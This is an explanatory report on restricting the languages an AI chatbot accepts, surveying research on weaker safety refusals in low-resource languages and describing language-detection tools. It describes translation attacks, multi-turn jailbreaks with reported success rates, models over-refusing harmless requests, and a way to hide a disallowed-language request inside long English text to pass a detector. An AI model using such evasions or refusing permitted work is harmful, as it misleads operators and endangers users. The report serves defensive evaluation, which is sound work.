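# Restricting the Languages an AI Model Accepts as a Safety Control

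## What a language restriction is and why operators consider one

A language allowlist is a rule that lets an AI system process text only in listed languages and rejects or diverts the rest. Some operators (organisations that run a chatbot for the public or their own staff) adopt one as a safety control because AI models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. The rule depends only on the language of a message, so it stops harmless questions in unlisted languages as well as dangerous ones.

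Suppose a clinic in Miami runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions and accepts only English and Spanish. A mother writes in Haitian Creole to ask whether her son can have a second dose of a fever medicine. A small program classifies her message as being in an unlisted language and blocks it before it reaches the chat model. She receives a fixed notice in English and Spanish, ideally with the number of an interpreter line. The clinic had good reason to worry about other languages, because staff had tested the chatbot and could read its conversations in English and Spanish, but nobody there knew what it would tell a parent in Creole about a child's dose.

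The clinic is invented, but Miami has many such patients. Mompelat (2025), in *Recommendations for Overcoming Linguistic Barriers in Healthcare*, describes Haitian Creole as the most widely spoken Creole language, with millions of speakers in Haiti and abroad, and reports that patients in Miami frequently switch between Creole, French, English and Spanish. Linguists call the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence code-switching, and it causes problems for any rule that assumes each message is in one language.

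### How a chat model learns languages, and how it learns to refuse

A chat model learns languages as a by-product of pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model processes an enormous amount of text and at each step predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When the prediction is off, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The model becomes good at the languages that fill the text and worse at those that barely appear. Some of what it learns in one language carries over to others, so it can often hold a conversation in a language that made up very little of its training text.

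The amount of training data available varies greatly between languages. According to the model card in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a model it released in April 2025, on about 40 trillion tokens of text and other data, and pretrained the Llama 4 family on 200 languages. For Haitian Creole, the freely available collections that Mompelat lists include some 80,000 text messages, 290,000 words from Wikipedia articles and 144 grammatically annotated sentences. Mompelat proposes to gather more from blogs, forums and news sites, but English would still have far more text.

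Haitian Creole is a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text in it is available for training, regardless of how many people speak it. Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource although about 230 million people speak it natively. They also distinguish a shortage of text from a shortage of tests. A language can have a fair amount of training text and still lack any safety test built for it, and the missing test may be the bigger problem for an operator deciding which languages to accept.

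Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer sensitive ones with care. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to both kinds of request, or have people or another model rank several answers and then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. With enough examples, the model learns to refuse to help with a poisoning, and to answer a frightened question about an overdose by advising the person to call for help.

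Most of the examples are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count from the previous year in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5 percent, were exclusively English. This is partly because this stage needs more than raw text. People who know the language well have to write plausible harmful requests and judge whether the answers are dangerous. The usual methods rely on large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human feedback, which many languages lack, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). The imbalance also perpetuates itself because developers often build new safety tools on existing datasets, so the tools cover the same languages.

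A model can therefore be better at understanding harmful requests in a language than at refusing them. Some of its refusal behavior in English carries over to other languages, but how much depends on the model and the language. In a translation attack, the attacker translates a harmful request into another language, hoping the model won't refuse it there, and then translates the answer back. The attacker only needs to know how to use a translation program.

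Researchers measure the result with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests tried

If 200 harmful requests produce 30 harmful answers, the harmful-answer rate is 15 percent. Researchers usually compare languages by translating the same requests into each one and computing its rate. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers, and a judge that reads Creole badly will misjudge the Creole answers.

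Operators can also add a guard model, a separate model that flags harmful requests or answers. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes Llama Guard 4, which labels a message safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm in an unsafe one. An operator can use a guard model to check both the user's request and the chat model's answer. But a guard model also learns from examples and has its own language limits. Meta built Llama Guard 3, an earlier version from 2024, to cover eight languages. A guard model that performs poorly in Creole gives the clinic little protection in the conversations where the chat model's own refusals may be unreliable.

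### Three reasons to limit languages

Operators restrict languages for reasons of safety, answer quality and review. These reasons often appear together in one policy, but each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

The safety reason concerns harmful answers to two kinds of users. The first is an attacker who doesn't need Creole but chooses it because the safeguards may be weaker. The second is the mother with the feverish child, who has no bad intent but may still get a dangerous answer. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an example of the second kind in Hausa, a West African language, in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An allowlist keeps out both users, which means refusing the mother outright.

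Answer quality is how well the chatbot answers in a language, apart from any harm. The best current models have closed most of the gap with English, at least on tests of knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists each Claude model's score on Global-MMLU, an exam-style test in 42 languages, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four models listed, reaches 99.8 percent in Spanish and 98.5 percent in Yoruba, a West African language. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 98.1 and 87.0 percent. An operator who chose a small model to save money therefore has a stronger case, on quality grounds, for accepting only a few languages than one who pays for a large model. Haitian Creole is not among the 15 languages in the comparison, and Anthropic advises customers to test any language they plan to use.

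It is hard to predict from exam scores how a clinic's chatbot will do with patients. PCP-Bot, built on a model from 2024, asks patients about their concerns before a visit and writes the doctor a summary of about 200 words in English. *Multilingual Evaluation of a Large Language Model-Based Primary Care Chatbot* reports a test in which 31 bilingual people played patients who spoke Mandarin, Spanish or Hindi. The test was done because it was unclear how far performance would fall in a multilingual clinic. Translation tools offer a rough comparison. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a brief for the California Health Care Foundation, reports accuracy of 83 to 98 percent in some settings for translation from English into languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, with a considerable decline for less-resourced languages. She also cites an older error in which "take with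 food" on a discharge sheet was translated as "eat it as food". This was a mistranslation rather than a failure to refuse, and safety training would not have prevented it.

Operators also cannot review conversations in languages their staff don't read. If a patient complains about a conversation in Creole and nobody on the staff reads Creole, the clinic cannot tell whether the complaint is fair. It also cannot sample old conversations for mistakes or check whether a guard model flagged the right ones. Staff could run the transcripts through a translation program, but they couldn't check its Creole either. Haynes notes that staff can correct a written translation before a patient sees it, while live interpretation leaves no time for that. A chatbot's reply is much closer to live interpretation. The Californian health organisations she studied mostly limit translation tools to low-risk material,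 such as reminders and pre-visit instructions, and use them to support human translators.

Different reasons for a restriction can lead an operator to allow different languages. A clinic with a Creole-speaking nurse can review conversations in Creole even though no one has tested the model's refusals in it. A model may answer well in Yoruba even though the operator doesn't know how it handles harmful requests in that language. Hiring a reviewer who speaks the language makes it possible to review conversations but doesn't improve the model's refusals. An operator that gives "safety" as its reason when the problem is staffing is likely to spend money on the wrong fix.

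### The case for restriction at its strongest

An operator can defend an allowlist on the grounds that its model is untested in a language such as Haitian Creole, even without evidence that the model is dangerous in that language. The operator is responsible for what its chatbot tells people, and it knows how well the safeguards work only from tests run in particular languages. A good result in English is weak evidence about Creole, because the training behind the refusals was also mostly in English. If the operator cannot run a Creole test or find anyone else's, opening the service to Creole speakers means trying the safeguards out on them. Failures would be hard to spot, since the staff cannot read the conversations and the patient may have no other source to compare. On this view, the responsible choice is to decline, send the person to a human, and add the language once somebody has tested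 the model in it.

Some developers' own documents support the argument. The Llama 4 model card on NVIDIA's site lists 12 supported languages, out of 200 in pretraining, and treats use in any other language as out of scope. Operators may adapt the model to further languages, but they are then responsible for doing so safely. The 12 include English and Spanish but not Haitian Creole, so a clinic that built on Llama 4 and followed the card would end up with a list much like the one in the example. Meta's earlier *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) stated that the company had not "optimized or safety tuned" Llama 3.1 for languages beyond the eight it supported. The Llama 3.1 model card, which NVIDIA also hosts, adds that the model may be able to produce text in languages beyond those that met Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. It strongly discourages developers from using the model for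 conversation in these other languages without further training and system controls.

Under that wording, an operator may serve the language once it has done the extra training and added the controls. The principle therefore does not support a language list that an operator never revisits.

How widely the argument applies also depends on what the blocked person gets instead. For the mother in Miami, a telephone interpreter is better than an untested chatbot, but a notice she cannot read, with no other help, may well be worse. Health care suits a restriction unusually well because, as Haynes explains, US health systems must already provide qualified interpreters at no cost to the patient. Most chatbot operators have no such service to offer.

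### How English-centred the safety research is

The argument relies on the claim that safeguards are untested in most languages, and the most thorough evidence for that claim is a survey of the research literature. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety presented from 2020 to 2024 at major conferences and workshops on language processing. Researchers had studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of text and speakers. They rarely studied any other language on its own rather than as one of several, and papers on English often did not clearly state which language they covered. The gap between English and other languages grew over the period.

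Little research has been published, though developers may run tests of their own. An operator cannot base a decision about Creole on those tests if they are unpublished. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers issue disclaimers for languages in which a model has had no safety training. This is milder than blocking those languages and leaves the choice with the operator or the user.

The survey came out in May 2025 and covers literature only up to 2024, which is old for this field. Some developers now publish safety results for several languages. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, across 16 areas of its usage policy. The headline figure pools all seven languages, so it could hide a weak result in one of them. Spanish was not included,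 so a clinic that used one of these models and served only tested languages would have to test Spanish itself before allowing it.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that the wider gap persists. Lemofouet and colleagues found that alignment methods were still designed largely around English and that African languages had fewer safety tests than other multilingual regions, though their review covered only studies written in English. Mustafa and Wu examined 37 sets of test questions published between 2019 and 2026. Nine of the ten that measure general ability focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 that measure safety. The sets were not a random sample, but the difference means that an operator will often find evidence about how well a model answers in a language and none about what it refuses.

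Even published safety tests can be weak in some of the languages they claim to cover. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) checked claims of multilingual coverage one language at a time. In one dataset, the Hausa portion fell below the translation quality threshold its own creators had set, while the Swahili portion, produced by the same process, passed comfortably. The dataset therefore served Hausa speakers badly because of problems that better work could have fixed. Onuoha and colleagues also found no native-language examples about self-harm in the two groups of African-language data they studied, although any clinic's chatbot has to expect the subject.

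## How well safety behaviour holds across languages

Researchers first measured the difference in 2023, when leading models refused harmful requests far less often in low-resource languages than in English. Later tests of single translated requests showed a much smaller gap, but long conversations often got past the safeguards in every language tested, including English. These later tests covered only a handful of low-resource languages, and most of the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025.

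### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. For 79 percent of the requests, at least one of several low-resource languages drew a harmful answer, compared with under 1 percent in English. Each language alone had a lower rate, so the 79 percent applies to an attacker who keeps trying different languages.

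*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set built from 314 harmful requests. Requests in low-resource languages, which have less training text, were roughly three times as likely to draw harmful content as requests in high-resource languages. This multiple is far smaller than the one for GPT-4, partly because the study compared groups of languages and did not count an attack as successful whenever any one of several languages worked.

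Both papers describe models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The papers showed that a model could refuse reliably in English and fail badly in other languages, but the rates they reported are of little use to an operator choosing a model today.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

In the months up to February 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, led a joint testing exercise with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The exercise covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

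The teams started with 699 English requests in five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (here, attempts to make a model disregard its instructions). They produced more than 6,000 new translations, partly by machine and partly by hand, and had native speakers check them. Some teams translated only part of the set. The Farsi team translated 248 requests and the Cantonese team 148, and neither translated the jailbreaking requests.

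A third language model and people who knew the language each graded every answer, and the human grade counted where they disagreed. Reviewers called an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. The set of requests also included some harmless ones, so the acceptability rate is not 100 percent minus the attack success rate.

Vij and colleagues report that, averaged over the languages, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, but they do not say which model was which. The better model scored above 80 percent in every language, and the weaker one scored above 60 percent. Both models' non-English results were within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. The two models differed by more than 11 points, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language.

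Results differed widely between categories, which the averages do not show. Jailbreaking produced the worst results in every language. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In most languages, the models protected best against intellectual property violations. English usually did better than the other languages, but on privacy it scored about 8 percent below the best other language with one model and about 14 percent below with the other. The English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the information anyway.

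The institute responsible for each language also wrote its own account, and these differ a good deal in what they measured.

| Language | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English, but the models rarely replied fully in Cantonese |
| Farsi | 21 cases, out of 496, in which the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi answer was not |
| French | About 1 percent from English overall; 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking, 6 to 8 points better on private information |
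| Japanese | Jailbreaking succeeded 63.7 percent of the time with one model and 33 percent with the other, against 26.3 and 23 percent in English |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaking attempts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Malay | Safeguards generally weaker than in English; some answers refused and then complied |
| Mandarin Chinese | Both models did worse than in English; 65 and 67 percent of answers to jailbreaking were acceptable |
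| Swahili | Up to 31 points between the two models within a single category |
| Telugu | Inconsistent safety, with many answers unrelated to the request |

The Japanese figures are the strongest evidence that a shortage of text does not explain everything. Japanese has plenty of text, yet one model was more than twice as easy to manipulate in Japanese as in English. On a different set of requests, about private and sensitive information, the same model did slightly better in Japanese, with 91.7 percent of answers acceptable compared with 89.6 percent in English, though this comparison used only 49 requests. An operator could not have predicted either result from the amount of Japanese on the web, and a model that behaves safely on one kind of harm may not do so on another.

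When reviewers rated an answer acceptable in one language and unacceptable in English, or the reverse, the content of the two answers differed in more than 80 percent of cases. In the rest, reviewers judged similar answers differently. Differences in reviewer strictness are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Vij and colleagues treat the results as indicative because their main purpose was to work out a testing method. Both models date from 2024. The researchers used one run per language, after checking in a few languages that repeated runs agreed. One person graded all the Farsi answers and one graded all the Telugu answers. The jailbreaking test put the operator's instructions and the attacker's text into a single message, which a real service normally keeps separate, so its success rates may not carry over to a deployed chatbot.

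### Translation alone and long conversations

Marx and Dunaiski's *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Each of the four African languages makes up less than 0.01 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training text.

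In the first experiment, each model received 47 requests from MultiJail, one message at a time. Translation alone mostly failed to draw harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 answered harmfully more than 10 percent of the time, with rates of 17.4 percent in Zulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili. On a set this small, 17.4 percent is about eight answers.

English had the lowest rate with every model, which suggests that some gap remained. Marx and Dunaiski tested whether language predicted harmful answers and got a p-value of 0.089, meaning that if language made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time. That is too often to count as a finding by convention, but 47 requests are also too few to show that the languages were equal. Any remaining gap for single translated requests was probably small on these models.

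The second experiment used 55 conversations in which the user pursued a harmful goal over several messages. The models failed often, including in English, where attack success rates ranged from 52.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Marx and Dunaiski first tested all seven models with machine-translated scripts, then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves with three of the models. The table gives the average attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

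| Language | Fixed script, machine-translated where needed | Native speaker continuing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73 | 88 |
| Afrikaans | 69 | 89 |
| Swahili | 62 | 63 |
| Zulu | 49 | 62 |
| Xhosa | 46 | 58 |

The choice of scripts partly explains the high English rate. They came from a collection of 537 conversations that had already succeeded against some model in English, so they do not represent ordinary attempts at misuse. The small sample also makes the rates imprecise. With 55 conversations, a measured rate of 70 percent for one model has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

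Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower attack success rates in Xhosa and Zulu to poor machine translation rather than stronger safeguards. They note that the rates rose by 12 to 13 points when native speakers took over, and that translation quality correlated strongly with attack success. But the English rate also rose by 15 points, and the English scripts had needed no translation. Some of the increase must therefore come from people adapting to the model's replies, or from the change from seven models to three. Individual skill also made a great difference, with success among the Zulu speakers ranging from 29 to 79 percent. Only one person tested Swahili.

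Despite these doubts, the two experiments together still show that, on these models, moving from one message to a long conversation raised the attack success rate far more than moving from English to a low-resource language did. This difference bears directly on how much misuse a language restriction can prevent, because the restriction does not affect English conversations.

### When a low rate means the model failed to answer

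Refusals and nonsensical answers both lower the attack success rate, so a model can appear cautious in a language it handles badly.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in another language. In English it refuses 90 and answers 10 harmfully. In the other language it refuses 50, answers 10 harmfully and gives 40 incoherent replies. The attack success rate is 10 percent in both languages. Among coherent replies, however, the harmful share is 10 percent in English and 10 out of 60, or about 17 percent, in the other language. If the next version of the model is fluent in that language and keeps the same ratio of refusals to harmful answers, its attack success rate will rise to about 17 percent, even though its coherent replies are no more likely to be harmful than before.

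Something similar happened in the Telugu part of the joint exercise. One of the models replied in English to more than 75 percent of the Telugu requests. When asked whether a named man was someone's father, a model produced an invented film career and a passage in English about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The reviewer marked many such answers harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, but asked whether a habit of producing irrelevant text might itself be dangerous in real use. The models almost never replied that they did not understand the language. The reviewer thought this would have been the most appropriate reply to most of the Telugu requests if nobody had rigorously tested the models in Telugu.

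Marx and Dunaiski found the same pattern in Xhosa and Zulu, which had the lowest attack success rates in the long conversations and also more unrelated or garbled output.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five small or medium-sized open models on 7,200 harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The requests came from 300 harmful questions, each reworded in six persuasive styles and machine-translated into the four languages. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers.

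One of the five, Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, had learned mainly from Hindi and English text. Its attack success rate was 68.3 percent in Hindi, 26.2 percent in Bengali and 23.2 percent in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn against concluding from these rates that the model is safer in Punjabi than in Hindi. A model with a weak grasp of Punjabi gives shorter and less coherent answers, which are less likely to meet the grader's standard for a successful attack. They also ranked another model's answers to identical requests and found that the model, Qwen3-8B, gave the least harmful answers in Punjabi. This could reflect either weak proficiency or real caution in Punjabi.

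The weakest language varied by model. Bengali had the highest rate with two of the models, reaching 81.7 percent with Gemma 3 4B, while Marathi was highest with Qwen3-8B, at 78.9 percent. Hindi was highest with Llama 3.1 8B, at 71.6 percent, although Hindi is one of the eight languages for which Meta says it safety-tuned Llama 3.1. Official support evidently gave the smallest version of that model little protection against persuasive wording. These rates don't show how large current models behave, but small open models are cheap to run, and an operator on a tight budget may well choose one.

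A model can also appear safe by refusing too much. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, compared two small open models in 11 languages besides English, using harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded sensitive. Outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few of the harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite fault and refused harmless requests in all 11 languages. This tendency to refuse would have raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test made up only of harmful requests, and an operator relying on that test would not have discovered the over-refusal until people were using the model.

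Poor command of the language is now a less likely explanation for a low rate in the strongest models, which score nearly as well in many languages as in English on knowledge tests. It is still a possible explanation for small models and for languages those tests don't cover.

### What developers report about current models

Anthropic published safety results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a September 2026 system card, the document a developer releases alongside a new model. When testers used the model through its programming interface with no further instructions, 94.67 percent of answers to harmful single messages were harmless. On Anthropic's own website, where the company places standing instructions before every conversation, the figure was 99.53 percent. Both figures are pooled over the card's seven languages, which include English, Arabic and Hindi.

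If the seven languages supplied equal shares of the requests, the rate of harmful answers in any one language could have been at most seven times the pooled rate. On the website, 0.47 percent of all answers were harmful, so no language's rate could have exceeded about 3.3 percent. Through the programming interface, 5.33 percent were harmful, so a single language's rate could have been as high as about 37 percent. The website result therefore almost rules out a serious failure in any of the seven languages, but the interface result does not. A clinic that builds its own chatbot would normally use the interface and write its own instructions.

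Judging from an earlier model in the series, a failure on that scale is unlikely. Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 97.84 percent of harmful requests, with minimal differences across the same seven languages, according to *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the model's April 2026 card. Its main weakness was the subject of illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than a quarter of the time. Illegal substances also accounted for most of the shortfall in Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes a typical case in which the model declined to name a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. The company grades strictly, so some answers it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use.

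Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects in the seven languages. It refused none through the interface and 0.34 percent on the website, so refusing too much does not explain its high safety scores.

None of the seven languages is usually classed as low-resource, although Hindi has little text on the web for its number of speakers. The results suggest that safety training now carries over well among major languages for single messages. They do not extend to Haitian Creole, or to Yoruba and the other languages for which the company publishes knowledge scores but no safety scores.

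Anthropic lists seven languages for its single-message tests but none for its tests of longer conversations, where failures are more common. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60 percent of cases through the interface and 94 percent on the website. For single messages on the same subject, the harmless rate was above 99 percent in both settings. A clinic's patients will often write more than one message, so the gap that matters most to the clinic may be in longer conversations, for which the tested languages are not stated.

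All these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They also describe the model without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds in production.

### How translation distorts the results

Most multilingual tests are translated from English, and translation can change what they measure. In the Malay part of the joint exercise, the translator used the neutral word *menyalin*, so a request to forge someone's handwriting became a request to copy it. A model that helps with copying has done nothing wrong, but the comparison with English treats the two requests as the same. Another request asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version changed the word to "Helo", and the model refused because it said this was not an English word. Vij and colleagues would count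 that as a difference between languages, though it has nothing to do with safety.

Translation programs built on chat models may refuse to translate a harmful request or may tone it down, because those models have had safety training. Al Sahili and colleagues had a model translate conversations and prompts from two English collections into 11 languages, 6,820 items in total. In the first pass, 978 items (about 14 percent) failed automatic checks, some because the model refused and others because the output was broken or incomplete. After repeated attempts, only four items were missing.

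If the researchers had dropped the failed translations, they might have removed the most harmful requests from some languages but kept them in English, making those languages look safer than they were. Even among translations that passed the checks, 1.2 percent of the items they audited were still in English. A second model rated 99.6 percent of the translations it assessed as keeping their meaning, but Al Sahili and colleagues treat this as a screening result because that model can also be wrong.

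To remove bad translations, Marx and Dunaiski translated each prompt back into English, compared the result with the original and kept only the prompts that scored well above average. This left 47 of 314 single requests and 55 of 537 conversations. The remaining translations are better, but the sample is very small and probably consists of prompts with plain wording that a machine can translate easily.

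Even a perfectly translated prompt can test something different in another language. The joint exercise tested whether the model would assist a copyright violation by asking it about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But the Cantonese reviewer was judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so reproducing the poem was legal. The Farsi team translated into formal Farsi, although people chatting online often use a substantially different informal variety, so good results in the test may not reflect the answers real users get.

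### How automated grading distorts the results

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. In the joint exercise, people checked the model's grades. They disagreed with them most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of grades), followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, the rate was no more than 5 percent.

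In the Japanese team's published count for 400 requests, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, while the automated judge flagged 41. For the other model, the reviewers found 30 and the judge flagged 11. The reviewers agreed that every answer the judge flagged was unacceptable, so its only mistakes about harm were the unacceptable answers it missed.

| | Unacceptable, human reviewers | Unacceptable, automated judge |
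|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 of 400 (20 percent) | 41 of 400 (10 percent) |
| Second model | 30 of 400 (8 percent) | 11 of 400 (3 percent) |

A test that relied on the judge alone would have reported half the true rate of harmful answers for the first model and just over a third for the second. In French, however, the judge's ratings matched people's on whether an answer was acceptable 97 percent of the time, and most disagreements were about what counted as a refusal. If the judge misses half the harmful answers in one language and very few in another, its scores can't be used to rank the languages.

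The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer as safe because it opened with a warning, even though harmful instructions followed. The judge also had trouble with refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which tend to be indirect because a flat no would seem rude. In Farsi it detected refusals only at the start of an answer, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. Errors in detecting refusals distort the refusal rate more than the harm rate, but researchers often measure safety by the refusal rate.

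Cultural associations can also affect the grade. The Farsi team compared two versions of a request for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The hero was called Caleb in English and had an Afghan name in Farsi. The judge accepted the English version and rejected the Farsi one for endorsing illegal weapons.

Human grading also has weaknesses. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written an answer and what the automated judge had decided, which may have swayed them, so the Japanese team recommends hiding both in future. Korea's institute suggests replacing the choice between acceptable and unacceptable with several grades, because many answers fall in between. Until tests improve in these ways, a difference of a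 few points between two languages does not justify accepting one and blocking the other.

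## How a language allowlist works

An operator chooses which languages to accept, and software enforces that choice on every message. The software usually runs in the operator's application or on a gateway, a server that passes messages between the application and the chat model. It uses language identification, in which a program called a detector predicts which language a text is in and gives the prediction a confidence score.

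### One message from start to finish

LiteLLM's *Javelin Guardrails* gives a complete example of a rejection. LiteLLM is a gateway that can pass requests to many models, and it can call Javelin, a security service, before doing so. In the example, a user sends a Hindi sentence meaning "This is a message written in Hindi."

1. LiteLLM receives the sentence and sends it to Javelin before contacting the chat model.
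2. Javelin's detector returns the label "hi", the standard code for Hindi, with a score of 0.95 out of 1.
3. Javelin applies the operator's language policy, which does not allow Hindi, and marks the request for rejection.
4. LiteLLM returns an error with the words "language violation detected" and logs the violation. The chat model never receives the sentence.

The error has the code 500, which web software normally uses for a server fault. Unless the operator's application detects the reason and shows a proper notice, a Hindi speaker may think the site is broken.

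Many tools also compare the score with a threshold, the lowest score at which the operator is willing to rely on the label. The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
check(message):
    language, score = identify(message)

    if score < threshold:
        return action_for_uncertain_text     # pass, reject or divert
    if language is in allowed_languages:
        return pass
    return action_for_unlisted_language      # reject or divert
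```

A system can divert a message in an unlisted language instead of refusing it. Mastra's *LanguageDetector*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, can translate the message before the model receives it. It can also block the message, let it through with a logged warning, or just record the language. Some operators may prefer to pass the person to a member of staff.

An operator can fill in the allowlist without restricting any languages. In F5's *Language Identification*, a check that runs on F5's AI gateway, the list has no effect until the operator turns on a separate rejection setting, which is off by default. LiteLLM runs the Javelin check only on requests that specify it, unless the operator sets it to run by default. An operator can catch either mistake by sending a test message in an unlisted language.

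### Scores and thresholds

A typical detector computes a raw number for each language it knows and converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of language i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw number for language i, and n is the number of languages the detector knows. When the text is clear, one language gets nearly the whole total. *Language Detector processor*, from the software company expert.ai, gives the example of an English article about coffee tables that scores 0.923 for English and under 0.005 each for German, Spanish and Russian. A high score means the text fits one known language much better than the others, but the label can still be wrong.

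Raising the threshold can make a restriction looser or stricter, depending on what the software does with uncertain text. Suppose a service accepts only English, and its detector correctly labels one English message and one Swahili message, each with a score of 0.7.

| Message | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8, uncertain text passes | Threshold 0.8, uncertain text rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, score 0.7 | Passes | Passes | Rejected |
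| Swahili, score 0.7 | Rejected | Passes | Rejected |

A higher confidence threshold makes the software treat more text as uncertain. If the software accepts uncertain text, more text in unlisted languages gets through. If it rejects uncertain text, it causes more false rejections, blocking people who wrote in an accepted language.

Mastra's tool acts only when the score exceeds the threshold, so uncertain text passes. F5's check has a default threshold of 0.5 and labels anything below it "unknown". F5 requires every detected language to be on the list but does not specify whether "unknown" counts as a detected language, so an operator has to test this.

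Sometimes the detector returns no answer, for example because the service behind it is down. Mastra lets the operator choose whether to assume the message is in an accepted language and let it through (failing open) or stop the request (failing closed). During an outage, failing open leaves a clinic with no language restriction, while failing closed blocks even its English and Spanish speakers.

### LLM Guard's Language scanner

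LLM Guard is a free toolkit from the security company Protect AI that checks text sent to and from a chat model. Protect AI no longer maintains it. Its code repository closed on July 9, 2026, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on a competing vendor's blog. Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a review updated in October 2026, notes that the package still installs but advises new users to choose something else. LLM Guard's language check is still worth studying because the documentation is detailed and some current products have similar limits.

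Protect AI's *Language Scanner* gives translation attacks as a reason to use the check and cites the 2023 paper that introduced MultiJail. It also mentions attackers who overload a model with code or special characters. The scanner may do little against them, because a string of symbols may not resemble any language strongly enough to pass the threshold, in which case the scanner accepts the text and gives it a risk score of 0. An operator who looks only at messages with high risk scores would miss these messages.

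The page gives the number of languages as 22 but lists only 20. The detector's Hugging Face page, *xlm-roberta-base-language-detection*, confirms that the number is 20. The languages include English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Swahili, but not Zulu, Hausa or Haitian Creole. F5's check covers the same 20.

This is a small number for a language detector. expert.ai lists well over 100 language codes, and Google's *Language detection guide* describes a detector that distinguishes 110 languages, takes up 315 kilobytes and needs about a third of a millisecond on a phone. LLM Guard's scanner averaged 243 milliseconds on one ordinary cloud server and about 8 on another with a graphics processor and optimised software. The times are not directly comparable because Google and Protect AI used different texts and machines, but a detector can cover more languages without being large or slow.

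Protect AI's developers also changed detectors twice within about five weeks of introducing the scanner in October 2023, according to the company's *Changelog*. Detectors support different languages, so a software update can change whom the same allowlist blocks. Operators therefore need to repeat their tests after each update.

#### Whole messages or single sentences

The scanner can classify a message as a whole or sentence by sentence. If it classifies the whole message, five sentences in English may outweigh one in Swahili, and the message may pass. An attacker could therefore hide a harmful request in a disallowed language inside a long English message.

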